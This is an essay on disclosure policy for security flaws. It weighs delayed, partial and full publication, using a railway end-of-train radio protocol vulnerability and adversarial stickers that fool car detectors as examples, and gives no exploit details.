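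CISA scored the flaw 8.1 out of 10 under one version of the standard severity system and 7.2 under a newer one. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), from the security blog mbgsec, complains that the need for an attacker to be nearby lowered the score, and that the system wasn't designed for industrial equipment. The complaint about proximity is partly fair, because trains regularly pass through places where anyone can stand close to the track. But an attacker who has to be near each train is less dangerous than one who can reach every train over the internet.

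### What a publication date can mean without a fix

If a flaw can't be fixed by the publication date, the deadline can't speed up a repair, and publishing the full finding may help attackers for as long as the equipment stays in use. There are reasonable arguments for waiting, for publishing part of the finding and for publishing all of it.

The case for delaying publication of a flaw is strongest when the vulnerable devices are already being replaced. Suppose a railway has 20,000 of these devices and replaces 2,000 a year. If a researcher publishes the details now, the exposure totals 100,000 device-years, because the number of old devices falls steadily to zero over ten years. If the researcher waits three years, 14,000 devices remain and the total is 49,000 device-years, so the delay removes about half the exposure that follows publication. But if the railway hasn't started replacing devices,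 all 20,000 will still be in use after three years. Waiting then only postpones the danger, and it may remove the railway's main reason to start replacing them.

A researcher who agrees to wait should therefore ask for evidence of progress, such as orders for new equipment or the number of devices replaced each year. Hearing that a committee is studying the flaw shouldn't be enough to justify repeated delays. During the wait, operators also have no reason to take precautions unless someone warns them privately.

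Partial publication means naming the affected equipment, the possible harm and any protective measures, while withholding the details needed to carry out the attack. Operators can then plan, passengers can ask questions, and buyers can demand better equipment. How much this protects depends on the flaw. A skilled engineer who learns that a radio protocol has weak authentication already knows where to look. The printed design of an adversarial sticker may take weeks to develop, so withholding it can leave a casual attacker with most of the work still to do. It also prevents other researchers from checking the claim, although the finder could share the design with a trusted laboratory or other carmakers.

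Full publication is easiest to defend after other approaches have failed. It lets independent engineers test the claim and look for protections that the maker missed, and it makes the flaw harder for the industry to dismiss. mbgsec praises CISA for supporting researchers who disclose in full "when all else fails". The train flaw supports this view, since the devices had still not been replaced after years of limited attention. But anyone who publishes a working method in the hope of putting pressure on the railway also puts train crews at risk. Crews are the people most exposed to a sudden brake command, and they have no control over which equipment the railway buys.

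It would be better to keep the 90-day deadline but publish only a warning at that point. The finder or a mediator could name the product, describe the danger, list interim measures and give the maker's timetable for replacement. Details of how to exploit the flaw could be withheld for as long as the maker meets that timetable, with someone other than the maker checking its progress. If the maker refuses to give a timetable or abandons it, the case for withholding the details weakens, though a flaw in a train's brakes would still justify more caution than a flaw in a door lock.

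This arrangement suits a railway device better than a weakness in every learned detector, because nobody can set a date for replacing machine learning. If stickers fool one car, its maker could still commit to a date for retraining its model or adding a map check. But no company controls the repair when a researcher finds a general method of designing such stickers, and delaying publication mainly benefits the few companies that received the report. The researcher could give carmakers a few months to test their own vehicles, then publish the method but withhold any finished design that still works on cars in use.
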